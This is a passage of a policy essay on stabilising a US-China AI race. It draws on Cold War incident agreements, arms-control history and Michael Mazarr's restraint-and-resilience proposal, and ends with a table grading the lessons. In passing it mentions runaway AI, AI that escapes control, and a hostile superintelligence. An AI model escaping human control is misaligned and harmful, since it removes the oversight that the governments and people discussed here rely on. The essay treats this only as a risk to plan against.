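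Even a prompt and accurate message might not reassure anyone. Suppose that power stations fail across China, and Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that the United States attacked them. Washington sends a message blaming a company's runaway AI. If Washington would send this message in 80% of accidents, but also as a cover story in 60% of attacks, the leaders should lower their estimate of the chance of an attack only from 50% to 43%. If it would use the cover story in only 10% of attacks, they should lower it to 11%.

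The channel therefore needs messages that an attacker would not want to send, such as a warning before the damage is visible or technical details that help the victim stop the attack. Engineers on both sides would have to agree in advance what those details should be, which is a good reason to hold the dialogue regularly even if its early meetings achieve little.

### Lessons from long rivalries

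If the AI race is slow, the quieter years of the Cold War may be a better guide than its crises. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships regularly harassed each other, and some collided. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and four years later the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. They promised to keep their ships at a safe distance, to stop simulating attacks on each other and to meet every year to review complaints. Naval officers ran these meetings and kept holding them in the 1980s, when relations were much worse.

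A 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents is an even closer model for the AI channel. Each side promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that could detonate one of its nuclear weapons, and to give advance notice of some missile tests. The officers on duty did not have to decide in an emergency which kinds of events to report, whereas officers using the AI channel today would.

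Long rivalries also supply warnings. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned germ weapons, came into force in 1975 without inspections. The Soviet Union had already begun to hide a huge weapons programme inside an apparently civilian organisation, Biopreparat. Western governments learned the programme's size only when one of Biopreparat's directors defected in 1989. Biopreparat has a lot in common with a secret AI project, because both look civilian from outside and depend mainly on knowledge.

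Arms control is also slow. The first talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons ran from November 1969 to May 1972. If the time horizon of AI models kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow more than 300-fold during talks that long.

Arms control was also tied to crises. American, British and Soviet diplomats had been discussing a nuclear test ban since 1958 with little success. Nine months after the Cuban crisis, they took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning all but underground tests, and the hotline dates from the same summer. The long rivalry produced most of the technical ideas, but leaders didn't use them until a crisis frightened them into it. AI rivals might not have a scare that pushes them to agree, or might have one too late.

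Long rivalries are better evidence than crises on what an agreement should contain, although crises are more useful for understanding when leaders sign one. This is an argument for drafting detailed AI agreements now, even if neither government is ready to accept them.

### Restraint and resilience

Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, has proposed a policy for a slow race without threats. His paper *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that MAIM misunderstands what kept the peace in the Cold War. Each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM instead relies on a standing threat to strike first on ambiguous evidence. Mazarr also doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. This objection applies more to bombing than to covert sabotage, which could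 target a single training run.

Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and take further measures to build confidence. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so that it did not fall far behind. It would make society more resilient by protecting power grids and other infrastructure, improving cybersecurity and spreading out its data centres. Mazarr considers resilience the most important part of the proposal.

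Most of this agrees with George's rules, especially the advice to avoid looking ready to attack. It also avoids the problem of red lines, because a country can protect its power grid without deciding when a rival has gone too far. Many of the same defences would help against criminals, terrorists and AI that escapes control, which Mazarr expects to be a more frequent danger than a sudden bid for dominance.

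However, some parts of the plan would conflict if both countries followed it. Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about AI in China and elsewhere, but also suggests hiding parts of US AI infrastructure to protect them from attack. If China hid its infrastructure too, each country would know less about the other. If each also invested enough to be sure of not falling behind, they would still be racing. A promise not to attack has a drawback too, since it would reassure a government running a reckless project as much as one running a careful one.

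The proposal depends most on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and take years to produce military or economic advantages. In that case, no country would gain control over the rest in a single moment, and leaders would have less reason to panic. Mazarr accepts that this could change if a single clear threshold appeared on the way. Automated AI research might be such a threshold, and several forecasters now expect it within about a year.

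Better defences would still be worth having in a fast race, though they take time to build and might not stop a hostile superintelligence. A promise not to attack would probably fail first, because a government that expected to lose everything within months would have little reason to keep it. Restraint and resilience therefore look like the better policy while the race remains slow, and governments would have to start early to benefit.

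### How the lessons fare

In the table, a lesson "holds" if a slow AI race already meets the condition that made the lesson work. It "holds if adapted" if governments could meet that condition by changing what they do, and "fails" if they probably could not.

| Lesson | Condition it needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Keep political control | Governments command the people who act | Holds if adapted: laws must give governments control over what companies develop |
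| Build in pauses | A pause gives the rival the next move | Holds if adapted: rivals must pause together |
| Match moves to diplomacy | Departments follow one policy | Holds if adapted: the same officials must coordinate chip controls and AI talks |
| Limit aims | The rival can grant the demand | Holds if adapted: the aim must be safety and not victory |
| Avoid signs of imminent attack | Nobody needs to be ready to strike at once | Holds, unless states adopt MAIM |
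| Show a wish to negotiate | Leaders have time and reason to meet | Holds |
| Leave a way out | The rival can retreat and keep its basic interests | Holds if adapted: benefits must continue for years |
| Throw away the steering wheel | The rival sees the commitment in time, believes it will last and prefers giving way | Fails for a commitment to race |
| Build a reputation for resolve | Others can see who stood firm | Holds if adapted: a record of keeping agreements matters more |
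| Make private concessions | A few people can deliver them and keep the secret | Fails for limits on companies |
| Communicate directly | Informed officials answer, and the rival can check what they say | Holds if adapted: the channel needs defined incidents and technical staff |
| Verify a retreat | The rival can count what leaves, and its return would be slow | Holds if adapted for chips; fails for trained models |
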